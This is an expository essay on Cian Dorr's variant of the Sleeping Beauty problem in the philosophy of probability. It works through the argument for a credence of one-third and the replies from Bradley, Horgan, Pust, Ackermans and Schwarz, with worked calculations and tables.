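# Dorr's variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem and the argument for one-third

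## The Sleeping Beauty puzzle and Dorr's version of it

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of probability about how confident a person should be about the result of a coin toss when the toss determines how many times she wakes up and she does not know what day it is. Most philosophers who have written on it answer either one-third or one-half. In 2002 the philosopher Cian Dorr defended one-third by analogy. He changed the story a little, worked out the answer in the changed story, and held that the change could not matter. His critics have mostly disputed the claim that the two stories are alike rather than the arithmetic.

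### The original case

The standard form of the puzzle comes from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000). Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, send her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget having woken, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes on Monday, she cannot tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday. How strongly should she believe that the coin landed heads?

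Elga stipulates that the drug resets Beauty's beliefs to what they were just before she fell asleep. The puzzle works even if no such drug exists, as long as Beauty believes the story.

Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence* and measure it on a scale from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). On Sunday Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, because she knows the coin is fair. Nobody disputes this, but philosophers disagree about what her credence should be on Monday.

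When she wakes she is ignorant of two things, and they are different in kind. How the coin landed is a fact about what the world contains. What day it is now is a fact about where she stands within the world. Suppose the coin landed tails: then both wakings happen, and Beauty could know the entire history of the world, both wakings included, and still wonder which of them she is living through. Evidence on this sort of question is *self-locating*, or *indexical*, since it takes a word like "I", "now" or "today" to express it. Putting the coin and the day together gives four possibilities:

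- H1: the coin landed heads and it is Monday.
- H2: the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday.
- T1: the coin landed tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday.

In the original case Beauty sleeps through H2. So if she is awake, she is in H1, T1 or T2, and heads is true only if she is in H1.

### One-third and one-half

Elga argues that the three remaining possibilities deserve equal credence. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails. T1 and T2 would feel exactly the same to her and belong to the same world, so she would have no reason to favour either, and P(T1) = P(T2). Now suppose she learned instead that it was Monday. The researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, after the first waking, and it should make no difference to her if they do. She would then be considering a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet, so her credence in heads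 should be 1/2, which makes P(H1) = P(T1). The three credences are equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/3. A quicker argument for 1/3 is that if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. He argued that credences should change only in response to new, relevant evidence, and that Beauty gets no such evidence about the coin when she wakes. Her credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and she already knew then that she would wake at least once. When she wakes, her credence should therefore be 1/2 in H1 and 1/4 in each of T1 and T2.

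Lewis's answer has an odd consequence, which follows from the usual rule for learning from evidence. The rule is *conditionalization*: on learning E, a person's new credence in A should equal her old credence in A given E, that is,

new P(A) = old P(A and E) ÷ old P(E).

If Lewis's Beauty is told that it is Monday, she rules out T2, and her credence in heads becomes (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, calls this "a bitter pill to swallow". Philosophers who accept this result are *Lewisian halfers*. *Double halfers* also start at 1/2 but stay there when Beauty learns that it is Monday, so they give up conditionalization for that evidence. Those who side with Elga are *thirders*, and they are the majority in print.

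The thirder position is awkward too. Elga agrees with Lewis that when Beauty wakes, she gets no new information that rules out a way the world might be. He still holds that her credence in heads should fall to 1/3, because her position in time is now relevant to how the coin landed, though it wasn't on Sunday. A halfer can fairly object that Beauty changes her mind without discovering anything, whereas in Dorr's version she does discover something.

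### Dorr's case

This account of Dorr's version follows the long quotation in *Sleeping Beauty*, Bradley's (2003) critical note on the argument. Beauty now wakes briefly on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands. The toss affects only her memory. If the coin lands tails, she gets the same drug as in the original puzzle, and on Tuesday she remembers nothing of Monday. If it lands heads, she gets a weaker drug that only delays her memories of Monday. For the first minute of Tuesday she is exactly as she would have been on the strong drug. Then the memories "come flooding back", and she realises that it is Tuesday and that the coin must have landed heads.

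So she can be awake in four situations, and for the first minute she cannot tell them apart. After that minute, she can tell whether she is in H2.

When Beauty wakes, two principles together give each of the four possibilities a credence of 1/4. The first is Lewis's own rule that only new relevant evidence should change a credence. Beauty wakes without memories on both days however the coin lands, so she learns nothing about the toss from waking, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2. The second is Elga's restricted principle of indifference. H1 and H2 belong to the same world and at first feel the same to her, so they get equal credence, and so do T1 and T2 for the same reason. Ackermans reaches the same figure differently for a closely related story. As far as Beauty can tell, the day and the toss are independent, so her credence in "heads and Monday" is 1/2 × 1/2.

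One can resist even this by supposing that Beauty carries forward her Sunday certainty that her next waking would be on Monday. She would then wake up certain that it is Monday and never give H2 any credence. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, calls this view steadfast halfing and rejects it because she would be badly wrong if she woke on Tuesday with the same certainty. Lewisian halfers cannot accept it either, since they think Beauty learns something when she is told that it is Monday.

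**A minute later, H2 gets 0 and the rest get 1/3.** Suppose the minute passes and no memories return. Call this evidence E. If Beauty were in H2, E would be impossible. In H1, T1 and T2, E was bound to happen: on Monday there is no earlier waking to remember, and on the Tuesday after tails the memory is gone for good. Conditionalization then gives

P(heads given E) = P(H1) ÷ [P(H1) + P(T1) + P(T2)] = (1/4) ÷ (3/4) = 1/3.

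Evidence that is equally likely under several possibilities does not change the ratios between their probabilities. H1, T1 and T2 were equally probable before the minute passed, and E was certain under all three, so they are equally probable afterwards. To keep heads at 1/2, Beauty would have to move all of H2's 1/4 probability to H1 and none to T1 or T2, but the absence of memories is no more a sign of H1 than of T1.

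The drop is also the right size. When Beauty wakes, she gives credence 1/4 to her memories returning, which would raise her credence in heads to 1, and 3/4 to nothing happening, which would lower it to 1/3. The weighted average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, which is her credence in heads while she waits.

| | Dorr's case, on waking | Dorr's case, a minute later | Original case, thirder | Original case, Lewisian halfer |
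|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| H2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| T2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Heads in total | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Heads, if she then learns it is Monday | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

No memories return on Monday, however the coin lands, so Beauty can work out on Sunday that her credence in heads will have fallen to 1/3 by one minute after she wakes on Monday. The absence of returning memories is evidence only for someone who has lost track of the day. People are suspicious of the thirder's answer to the original case partly because it involves a predictable fall in credence, but anyone who accepts the calculation in Dorr's case has already accepted such a fall.

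### Other versions of the argument

In 2003, Frank Arntzenius published much the same argument as Dorr. According to White (2006), in *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, Arntzenius and Dorr reached it independently. In Arntzenius's version, Beauty does not wake on the Tuesday after heads but has a dream so vivid that she can tell it from waking life only by pinching herself, which does not hurt in the dream. If the pinch hurts, she can rule out H2, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before.

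Schwarz traces the argument further back, to Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). Their fifth example has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, three years before Elga wrote about it. They define a forgetful person's belief that she is at a given point as the chance of reaching that point, divided by the sum of the chances of reaching every point she cannot tell apart from it. For Beauty, H1, T1 and T2 each have a chance of 1/2, so the sum is 3/2 and each gets 1/3. The rule is meant to match how often she would be at each point if she went through the experiment again and again. They note that the formula resembles Bayes's rule only in its notation, because its denominator can be greater than one. Elga reads them as presenting a case for each of two answers and declining to choose between them.

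Schwarz's summary of the argument, which covers all three versions, appears to contain a slip. It says that Beauty receives a special signal on Tuesday if the coin lands *tails*, and that the lack of a signal then rules out one of the two heads possibilities. But if the signal came after tails, its absence would rule out T2, leave H1, H2 and T1, and raise the probability of heads to 2/3. In Dorr's story, the memories return after heads.

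### From Dorr's case back to the original

So far the argument applies only to Dorr's variant. To answer Elga's original puzzle, Dorr needs the further premise that Beauty should have the same credence in heads a minute after waking in his case as she should have on waking in the original. He points out that the minute's delay is the only difference between the two cases, and asks why it should affect what she ought to believe once it is over.

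White, who goes on to criticise the argument, spells out the reasoning behind the question. After the minute, Beauty's only relevant information is that she is in H1, T1 or T2. In the original case she has the same information from the start, so on this reasoning her credence should be the same in both cases.

This works if a person's credences ought to depend only on the evidence she has at the time. Many philosophers believe that, and if two people know exactly the same relevant things, it does seem strange that they should bet at different odds because one of them spent a minute considering a possibility that turned out to be false. But conditionalization does not imply this claim. It is a rule for updating old credences, so two people who start with different credences can end up with the same evidence and still differ. In Dorr's case, Beauty reaches 1/3 by updating from a state in which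 her credence in H2 was 1/4, and she is never in that state in the original case. Someone can therefore consistently hold that the answer is 1/3 in Dorr's case and 1/2 in the original. Bradley accepts the calculation but rejects the transfer to the original case, and so does Schwarz, for different reasons.

Horgan (2007), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, applies the same arithmetic directly to the original case, without the second story. On waking, his Beauty sets aside the fact that the experimenters have woken her today. Relative to the rest of what she knows, H1, H2, T1 and T2 have 1/4 each. When she puts the fact back, H2 goes to 0 and heads gets 1/3. Horgan believes that this captures the spirit of Dorr's argument and Arntzenius's. It avoids transferring a result from Dorr's case to the original, but the 1/4s are credences that Beauty never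 has, and one of them goes to a possibility in which she would be asleep and unable to assign credences to anything. Joel Pust has objected on this point. In Dorr's case, there is a minute when Beauty is awake and can't yet rule out H2, which is why the first step of his argument is so hard to dispute.

The two stories differ a little more than Dorr's question suggests. White points out in a footnote that the "unmodified" story Dorr compares his case with is not quite Elga's, because Beauty also wakes on Tuesday after heads, with her memories of Monday intact from the first moment. Removing the minute's delay from Dorr's case gives this intermediate case, and then letting Beauty sleep through the Tuesday after heads gives Elga's original.

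In a later note, *A challenge for halfers*, Dorr admits to having "sneakily changed the story" and explains why. He thinks 1/3 is exactly right only if the expected amount of conscious, minimally rational life in the universe does not depend on the toss. In Elga's story it depends slightly on the toss, since tails gives Beauty an extra waking, but in ordinary circumstances the effect is negligible. Dorr thinks that if Beauty knew she was the only rational being in the universe, and that tails would double the length of her conscious life, her credence in heads on waking should be 1/2. To get 1/3 even in that case, he says, one would have to skew one's credences from the outset towards worlds with more life, which he finds implausible.

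A toy model (not Dorr's own) shows the size of the effect. It gives the heads world and the tails world half of the credence each, and spreads each half evenly over all the waking moments in that world. If other people have N waking moments in each world, and each of Beauty's wakings counts as one more, then heads gets (N + 2) ÷ (3N + 4) in the original case. This is 1/2 when N = 0 and about 0.336 when N = 100. For a planet with billions of people, it is practically indistinguishable from 1/3. In the intermediate case, where both worlds contain the same number of waking moments, it is exactly 1/3 for every N. So Dorr's considered view is that moving from the intermediate case to the original changes the credence in heads in principle, but by almost nothing in practice. Halfers are unlikely to put much weight on this difference. Schwarz, for one, remarks that his argument for 1/2 would work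 even if Beauty were awake on the Tuesday after heads, as long as nobody had reset her memory.

That makes the argument depend almost entirely on removing the delay. White reports that Dorr appeals at this step to "sorites-style reasoning", named after the ancient puzzle about how many grains one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. Such reasoning would start from the fact that nothing in the calculation depends on the delay being a minute. If the memories took thirty seconds to return, Beauty's credence in heads would be 1/3 after thirty seconds, and if they took one second it would be 1/3 after one second. It would be very surprising if removing the last fraction of a second raised the answer to 1/2.

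Arguments of this form are often distrusted because a long series of plausible steps can lead to an absurd conclusion, usually through small errors that add up. Here the calculation gives exactly 1/3 for every delay greater than zero, so no such error builds up as the delay shrinks. A halfer who accepts the calculation can therefore reject only the last step, from a very short delay to none. She can say that this step is different in kind, because any delay gives Beauty some time awake when she cannot rule out H2, and without a delay she has no such time. She must then explain why that time should matter once it has passed, and what to say when the delay is too short for Beauty to form a credence before it ends.

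## Bradley's objection that the original case rules nothing out

Bradley's three-page reply to Dorr disputes only the step from Dorr's case back to Elga's, not the calculation. In Dorr's case, Beauty would have learned from returning memories that she was in H2, which would have raised her credence in heads to 1, so the absence of those memories must lower it. In the original case, she sleeps through the Tuesday after heads. No experience could reveal to her that she is in H2, so she never notices the absence of such an experience.

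A smoke alarm works in a similar way. If there is a working alarm in the kitchen, its silence is evidence that nothing is burning. If there is no alarm, the silence is evidence of nothing. Bradley thinks that Dorr has installed an alarm, and that what Beauty learns from its silence has no bearing on a story without one. (He also says that the missing memories are non-indexical information, which is a separate claim.)

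The note ends with an apparent slip. Bradley writes that in Dorr's case "a hypothesis that could have been eliminated has failed to be (H2)", but the uneventful minute does eliminate H2, as he says earlier. He presumably meant that H2 could have been confirmed and wasn't. The slip is easy to make because the note does not separate two objections to the original case. One is that Beauty never takes H2 seriously there, so she has nothing to eliminate. The other is that she could never learn that H2 is true, so she is not entitled to treat its falsity as evidence. These objections are distinct, because a person can take a possibility seriously for a while and yet never be able to learn that it is true.

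### Does Beauty ever give H2 any credence?

On Sunday Beauty is certain that it is Sunday. When she wakes, she is certain that she is awake, and she knows that in H2 she would be asleep. So her credence in H2 is 0 at both times. If old P(H2) = 0, then old P(not H2) = 1, and conditionalizing on "not H2" changes none of her credences. On this view, she has no reason to lower her credence in heads below 1/2.

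Horgan's calculation gives H2 a preliminary probability of 1/4 and removes it once Beauty takes account of being awake. This is meant to show that being awake rules something out. On Sunday, he says, Beauty knew only that the researchers would wake her *at least once*. Now she knows that they have woken her *today*. This is stronger information, because being woken today implies being woken at least once, but not vice versa. It also excludes H2, "heads, and today is Tuesday", which is consistent with everything she still knows from Sunday. Horgan adds that all updating starts from probabilities based on only part of what one now knows. Usually that part is what one knew before the new evidence came in, but he sees no reason why it must be.

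Pust (2008), in *Horgan on sleeping beauty*, replied that Horgan's account neglects important facts about epistemic probability. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty: Why Everyone Should Be a Thirder*, reproduces the argument in seven steps, roughly as follows. An epistemic probability is the degree to which an agent in some possible situation ought to believe a claim. Any agent in any situation ought to be certain that she is conscious now. Beauty also knows that she can be conscious now only if the researchers have woken her today. She ought therefore to be certain that they have, even when working out her preliminary probabilities, so the preliminary probability of H2 is 0. One can set aside a newspaper report and ask what one would have believed without it. Pust argues that nobody can do this with being conscious, because without consciousness there would be nobody to have the belief.

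In *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Horgan (2008) answered that it doesn't matter whether anyone could be in such a situation. His 1/4 measures how strongly a body of information supports H2, and information can support a claim that nobody could be in a position to believe. This seems right as far as it goes. A cosmologist can sensibly say that conditions in the early universe made life unlikely, even though nobody could have observed that life had failed to appear.

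To get from degrees of support to credences, Horgan needs the further premise that Beauty's credence should match the support her present evidence gives, and a halfer can reject it. Schwarz does so in *Terry Horgan on Sleeping Beauty*, a 2008 blog post, for two reasons. First, Horgan's Beauty ignores her memory of what she believed on Sunday, although a rational person normally trusts her earlier self if she has learned nothing relevant since. Second, she starts as if she had forgotten everything she ever knew, and has to learn about the experiment again. Schwarz credits David Chalmers with the suggestion that one side is asking what Beauty should believe if she updates her earlier beliefs sensibly, while the other is asking what her Monday evidence supports when taken alone. Schwarz answers 1/2 to the first question and allows that on some versions of the story the answer to the second may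 be 1/3.

The dispute with Pust went on for years. Horgan and Mahtani (2013), in *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, gave a new argument for 1/3 that permits a person to set aside evidence she already has and then conditionalize on it, and they held that Pust's objections do not affect it. Pust raised new objections, and Horgan replied in *Generalized Conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty Problem, II* that they called for some elaboration of the argument but did not undermine it. None of this forces a halfer to change her view, because she can grant Horgan that the 1/4 makes sense as a measure of support and still ask why a credence that Beauty never had should determine the credence she has now. Bradley's objection therefore survives Horgan's reply if it is read as a claim about what Beauty never believed.

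### Learning that H2 is false when one could not learn that it is true

The other complaint is that Beauty may conditionalize on "not H2" only if she could have learned H2 instead. This would apply even if she had once given H2 some credence. Ackermans, who finds a hint of this complaint in Bradley's note, states the requirement in terms of a *partition*, meaning that the things a person might learn must exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Dorr's case meets this requirement because Beauty will notice whether the memories return, but the original case does not, because in H2 she is asleep and learns nothing.

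The requirement comes from the usual proofs that conditionalization produces the most accurate beliefs on average. As Schwarz explains, these proofs assume that the agent is about to learn the answer to a question whose possible answers form a partition. Without that assumption, conditionalization can give the wrong answer, as in the Monty Hall puzzle. A prize is behind one of three doors. You pick door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is, always opens another door that has no prize behind it. Suppose he opens door 3. If you conditionalize on "the prize is not behind door 3", doors 1 and 2 get 1/2 each. But door 2 should get 2/3, because the host had to open door 3 if the prize was behind door 2, and could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if it was behind door 1. The two things you might have learned, "not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3", can both be true, so they do not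 form a partition.

You should still learn something when the Monty Hall host opens a door, but you should conditionalize on the fuller fact that the host *showed you* door 3. Ackermans cites a general correction of this kind by Miriam Schoenfield, which is to conditionalize on "I learn that E", and not simply on E, where the partition fails. The correction makes no difference in Beauty's case, because she learns that the researchers have woken her today if and only if they have. "I learn that they have woken me" and "they have woken me" are therefore both true in H1, T1 and T2 and false in H2. In *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, Bradley later defended the halfer's answer by appeal to selection effects, which are effects of the way one comes by one's evidence. Monty Hall shows that such effects can matter a great deal, but it gives no reason to ignore evidence just because one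 would not have noticed its opposite.

Ackermans has an example in which ignoring it would be absurd. You know it is June but have no idea which of the 30 days it is. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. If the coin landed heads and it is not June 1, in five seconds you will die instantly. Otherwise nothing will happen. Five seconds later, you find that you are alive.

While you wait, there are 60 combinations of day and result, each with probability 1/60. Surviving rules out the 29 in which the coin landed heads and it is some other day than June 1. One heads combination is left, along with all 30 tails combinations, so

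P(heads given survival) = (1/60) ÷ (31/60) = 1/31.

You could never have learned you were in one of the other 29, because you would have been dead. To keep heads at 1/2 for that reason, you would have to move all their probability to "heads and June 1".

| | While you wait | After surviving, by conditionalization | After surviving, with heads held at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, June 1 | 1/60 | 1/31 | 1/2 |
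| Heads, any other day | 29/60 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, June 1 | 1/60 | 1/31 | 1/60 |
| Tails, any other day | 29/60 | 29/31 | 29/60 |

In the last column, you also become slightly more confident than not that it is June 1, up from 1/30, though you have seen neither the coin nor a calendar. If 60 people went through this, one for each combination, 31 would survive, and only one of them would have had a coin that landed heads. A halfer who dislikes counting Beauty's two tails wakings as two people can't object to this count, since it includes each survivor only once.

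So it can't be a general rule that one may learn "not H2" only if one could have learned H2. The example proves less about Beauty herself, because a halfer can consistently accept 1/31. Your survival is a fact about the world, and it was thirty times as likely after tails as after heads, whereas Beauty was certain to wake at least once either way. Ackermans mentions the *halfer rule*, which some double halfers accept. It keeps the probability of a whole world fixed unless non-indexical evidence bears on it, and when a day is ruled out, it moves that day's probability to the remaining days in the same world. In Beauty's case, all of H2's probability goes to H1. But the toss in the June example happens on a particular date, so "heads on June 1" and "heads on June 5" belong to different worlds, and the halfer rule also gives 1/31. To challenge halfers, a thirder needs a case in which H1 and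 H2 are two days in one world, Beauty takes both seriously, and she could never learn that she is in H2.

### Beauty's lucid dreams

Ackermans constructs such a case by letting Beauty dream. However the coin lands, she has a lucid dream early on Monday and another early on Tuesday. In each, she knows that she is dreaming, reasons as well as she does when awake, and remembers the details of the experiment. The researchers wake her each afternoon, except on Tuesday if the coin landed heads. They erase her memories of Monday whichever way the coin lands, so during a dream she can't tell which morning it is.

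Her credence in heads while dreaming should be 1/2. She dreams on both mornings however the coin lands, so the dream gives her no evidence about the toss. Lewis can hardly object, since her evidence in the dream is her waking evidence without the fact that the researchers have woken her, which he considers irrelevant to the toss.

Now let x be her dreaming credence in H1. Her credence in H2 is then 1/2 − x, and T1 and T2 have 1/2 between them. When the researchers wake her, she rules out H2 and conditionalizes:

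P(heads) = x ÷ (x + 1/2).

This is below 1/2 whenever x is below 1/2, that is, whenever she gives H2 any credence. If she is 90% confident during the dream that it is Monday, both given heads and given tails, then x = 0.45 and her credence in heads on waking is about 0.47. This refutes the halfer's answer for this story without assuming that the two mornings are equally likely. If she does treat them as equally likely, each of the four possibilities has credence 1/4, so x = 1/4 and her credence in heads on waking is 1/3.

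The calculation is the same as Dorr's, with the dream in place of the minute. Dorr's Beauty could have learned H2 from her returning memories, and Arntzenius's from a pinch that didn't hurt, but Ackermans's Beauty goes on sleeping. Pust's objection to Horgan doesn't apply here either, because she is conscious during the dream without having been woken, so she really does have a credence of 1/4 in H2.

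Lewisian halfers cannot easily reject the last step, since they conditionalize when Beauty learns that it is Monday. Ackermans argues that waking is the same sort of discovery, because whether the researchers wake her today, like whether today is Monday, has an answer that stays the same from the dream to the afternoon. A halfer could point out that "Monday" and "Tuesday" form a partition, while in H2 Beauty never finds out that the researchers have let her sleep, but the correction for missing partitions leaves her credence at 1/3.

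The argument depends on whether the researchers erase Monday's memories after heads as well as after tails, a detail that most people pass over. If they erased them only after tails, Beauty would remember Monday while dreaming on the Tuesday after heads. A dream without such memories would then rule out H2 at once, and the original puzzle would arise again inside the dream. Many writers, including Dorr and Schwarz, describe the original experiment with this selective erasure. In Elga's own text, Beauty is given a drug after each waking, and in Lewis's, her Monday memories are erased however the coin lands. If Beauty doesn't dream, erasing those memories after heads affects only what she remembers on Wednesday. A halfer who relies on this detail has to say that it affects the answer. Ackermans notes that none of the writers who changed it remarked on the change, presumably because they didn't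 think it could affect the answer.

### What if she does not dream?

A halfer can accept all this but deny that it applies to a Beauty who doesn't dream. Ackermans replies that neither Elga nor Lewis says she doesn't dream, and that the princess in Charles Perrault's version of the fairy tale has very pleasant dreams. This reply is fair but has little force, because the halfer can stipulate a dreamless sleep, as Horgan did in 2007.

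A more serious reply is that even an ideally rational agent need not have credences in her dreams, or need not update from them when she wakes. Real dreamers can't access most of their memories and soon forget what they dreamed. One might say that the norms of rationality apply only to people who are awake. Ackermans objects that philosophers routinely apply those norms to things that are never awake, such as teams of scientists. One can also remove the dreams from the case, though this variation is not Ackermans's. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty at dawn on both days, let her fall asleep again, and wake her at noon unless the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. At dawn she gives each possibility 1/4, and at noon she gives heads 1/3. She can never learn H2, because in H2 she does not wake again after dawn. So the objection that H2 must be learnable fails whatever one thinks about dreams.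 The version with dreams is closer to Elga's story, in which Beauty does not wake at all on the Tuesday after heads.

Ackermans extends the result to a dreamless Beauty by relying on the principle that what one may believe depends only on one's present evidence. Dorr's own transfer needs the same principle. After the researchers wake her on Monday, the Beauty who dreamed knows everything the dreamless Beauty knows and also remembers a dream. That memory would matter if the researchers had caused dreams only after heads, or if someone had whispered the result in her ear while she slept. Neither happened, and she was going to dream on both days in any case. So her extra memory is irrelevant to the toss, and if she must believe heads to degree 1/3, so must the dreamless Beauty.

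Anyone who accepts this principle doesn't need the dream, because the principle would equally justify the inference from Dorr's variant to the original case. Bradley has to reject it, and so does any halfer who grants Dorr's calculation.

The dream makes the principle harder to reject. If Beauty should answer 1/3 after a lucid dream and 1/2 after a dreamless night, then Elga's puzzle has no answer unless we specify whether she had a lucid dream. A further difficulty is that Beauty could update in two ways after the dream. She could ignore it and update directly from her Sunday beliefs, which the halfer says leads to 1/2, or she could update from her credences in the dream and get 1/3. If the halfer prefers the second way, Ackermans asks why the dreamless Beauty shouldn't use it too, since she can easily work out what she would have believed if she had dreamed. The halfer's best answer is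 probably that a person should update the beliefs she actually had, not those she would have had with a different history. The dreamless Beauty would then update her Sunday beliefs, and the halfer has to show that there is a sound way of doing so that leaves her credence in heads at 1/2.

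## Schwarz's objection from how Sunday's beliefs should be updated

Schwarz offers halfers a way of updating Beauty's Sunday beliefs that leaves her credence in heads at 1/2. He grants Dorr more than most halfers do, because he accepts Horgan's calculation as a measure of evidence. On that measure, what Beauty knows on waking in the original case supports heads to degree 1/3, as does what she knows in Dorr's case once the minute has passed. But Schwarz denies that her credence should simply match her present evidence. He thinks she should revise her Sunday beliefs in the best way available, and he argues that this leads to a credence of 1/3 in Dorr's case and 1/2 in the original.

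### Scoring credences for accuracy

Schwarz compares ways of revising beliefs by their *accuracy*, which is how close the resulting credences come to the truth. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A forecaster with credence 0.8 in rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. Before he knows whether it will rain, he can calculate his *expected* score, the average of the possible scores weighted by how likely he thinks each outcome is.

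A measure is *strictly proper* if anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to score better than any others. The Brier score has this property, but Kierland and Monton (2003) point out in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs* that the plain difference, without squaring, does not. Under that measure, the forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting his actual credence of 0.8 and only 0.2 for claiming to be certain of rain.

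If the expected accuracy of Beauty's waking credences is a weighted sum of their accuracy in H1, T1 and T2, then under a strictly proper measure the best credences are the weights themselves, scaled to add up to 1. We therefore only need to settle how much weight each situation gets.

If only the Monday waking counted, H1 and T1 would each have weight 1/2, and the result would be steadfast halfing. But after tails, the reset gives Beauty the same credences on Tuesday as on Monday, which Schwarz calls *doxastic fission*. Suppose she knew that the coin would land tails. If she woke certain that it was Monday, her Brier scores for that belief would be 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, for a total of 1. With credence 1/2, she would score 1/4 each time, for a total of 1/2. Schwarz concludes that both wakings should count equally.

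Schwarz argues that Beauty should not be certain it is Monday even after heads, when there is no reset, because what is rational can't depend on something that could so easily have gone the other way. If it could, the best update after heads would make her certain of heads, and she would be right only by luck.

### Averaging and summing

Schwarz's proposal is to average accuracy over the wakings that follow each result of the toss. Heads has probability 1/2 and leads to one waking, so H1 has weight 1/2. Tails also has probability 1/2, but T1 and T2 share it, so each has weight 1/4. The expected accuracy is then

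1/2 × (accuracy in H1) + 1/4 × (accuracy in T1) + 1/4 × (accuracy in T2),

and the best credence in heads is 1/2.

In Dorr's case, Beauty wakes twice in the same state of mind however the coin lands. Each result's weight of 1/2 is split equally between two wakings, so each of the four possibilities has weight 1/4. When no memories return, she conditionalizes and her credence in heads falls to 1/3.

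This lets halfers explain why a minute should matter once it is over. The delay matters because Beauty knows on Sunday that it guarantees a second waking with the same beliefs after heads. This also suggests that the answer to the problem should change when the delay becomes too short for her to have any credences before the memories return.

The alternative is to sum, which gives every waking the full probability of the result that leads to it. In the original case, H1, T1 and T2 then have weight 1/2 each, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's rule, so heads gets 1/3. Summing gives the same answer in Dorr's case and the original, so Schwarz's objection depends on averaging.

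| Weights | H1 | H2 | T1 | T2 | Credence in heads without H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case, averaging | 1/2 | none | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Original case, summing | 1/2 | none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Dorr's case, averaging | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Dorr's case, summing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Kierland and Monton had already obtained both answers to the original puzzle. Beauty minimizes her expected total inaccuracy with a credence in heads of 1/3, and her expected average inaccuracy with a credence of 1/2. The expected total is 1/3 with credence 1/3 and 3/8 with credence 1/2. The expected average is 5/18 with credence 1/3 and 1/4 with credence 1/2. They found no conclusive reason to prefer either goal and thought a rational person could have either. They also held that when Beauty learns it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2 on both methods, whereas Schwarz,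 a Lewisian halfer, puts it at 2/3.

### Reasons for averaging

Schwarz argues for averaging with a story about teleportation. Fred lives on a planet called Sunday, which has two moons, Monday and Tuesday. While he sleeps, a machine will scan his body, destroy it, and rebuild it on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, the machine will also build a copy on Tuesday. Averaging leaves Fred's credence in tails at 1/2 when he wakes, while summing raises it to 2/3.

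Schwarz thinks the rise is a mistake, since Fred has forgotten nothing and has learned nothing he didn't expect. The rise would also violate *Reflection*, the principle that a person's credence in a claim about the world should equal the credence she expects to have later. Summing would also make us more and more confident, without any relevant evidence, in interpretations of quantum mechanics on which people constantly split into copies. Kierland and Monton make a similar point with a case in which God creates 999 duplicates of Beauty if a fair coin lands tails. The reasoning that leads to a credence of 1/3 in heads with one duplicate leads to a credence of only 1/1000 with 999.

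Summing accuracy scores also ranks outcomes strangely. If scores are positive, ten copies with a poor score of 0.2 each have a higher total than one person with an excellent 0.9. If scores are negative, one badly informed person can have a higher total than many well-informed ones. Averaging the scores avoids both results.

These are good reasons to prefer averaging to summing in Fred's case, but they give less support to 1/2 in Beauty's. Schwarz himself notes that Fred doesn't exist on Tuesday after heads, whereas Beauty exists then but is asleep. Fred's evidence therefore arguably supports heads to degree 1/2, so a thirder who matches credences to evidence can agree with Schwarz about Fred without averaging.

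The comparison also fails by Wednesday. In Schwarz's blog post *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, the machine moves Fred on to a third moon the next night, but after tails it destroys the Monday copy and moves only the Tuesday one. If Fred wakes there, he can rule out having been the Monday copy after tails, so his credence in heads rises to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3. Schwarz is inclined to accept this for Fred but not for Beauty, who was certain to wake on Wednesday, and he warns against relying too heavily on the analogy.

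### When do the researchers erase her memories?

Ackermans objects that the averaging rule gives 1/2 only with the selective erasure in Schwarz's version of the experiment. The rule counts every later moment at which Beauty's credences result directly from the update she chose on Sunday. In Lewis's version, she loses her Monday memories after heads as well, so she wakes on Wednesday with no memories since Sunday. Wednesday therefore takes half of the weight H1 would otherwise have. H1, T1 and T2 then have weight 1/4 each, so her credence in heads is 1/3.

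Elga's Beauty takes the drug after every waking, so after tails, too, Wednesday takes a share. H1 has weight 1/4, while T1 and T2 have 1/6 each, and her credence in heads on waking is

(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/6 + 1/6) = 3/7.

These differences are hard to defend, because the three versions differ only in what Beauty remembers on Wednesday, and when she wakes on Monday she knows that it isn't Wednesday. Schwarz could try to leave Wednesday out of the calculation, but he says that the rule should plausibly extend to later wakings when Beauty has different evidence. He also uses that extension to show that a Beauty who immediately learns it is Monday should have credence 2/3 in heads.

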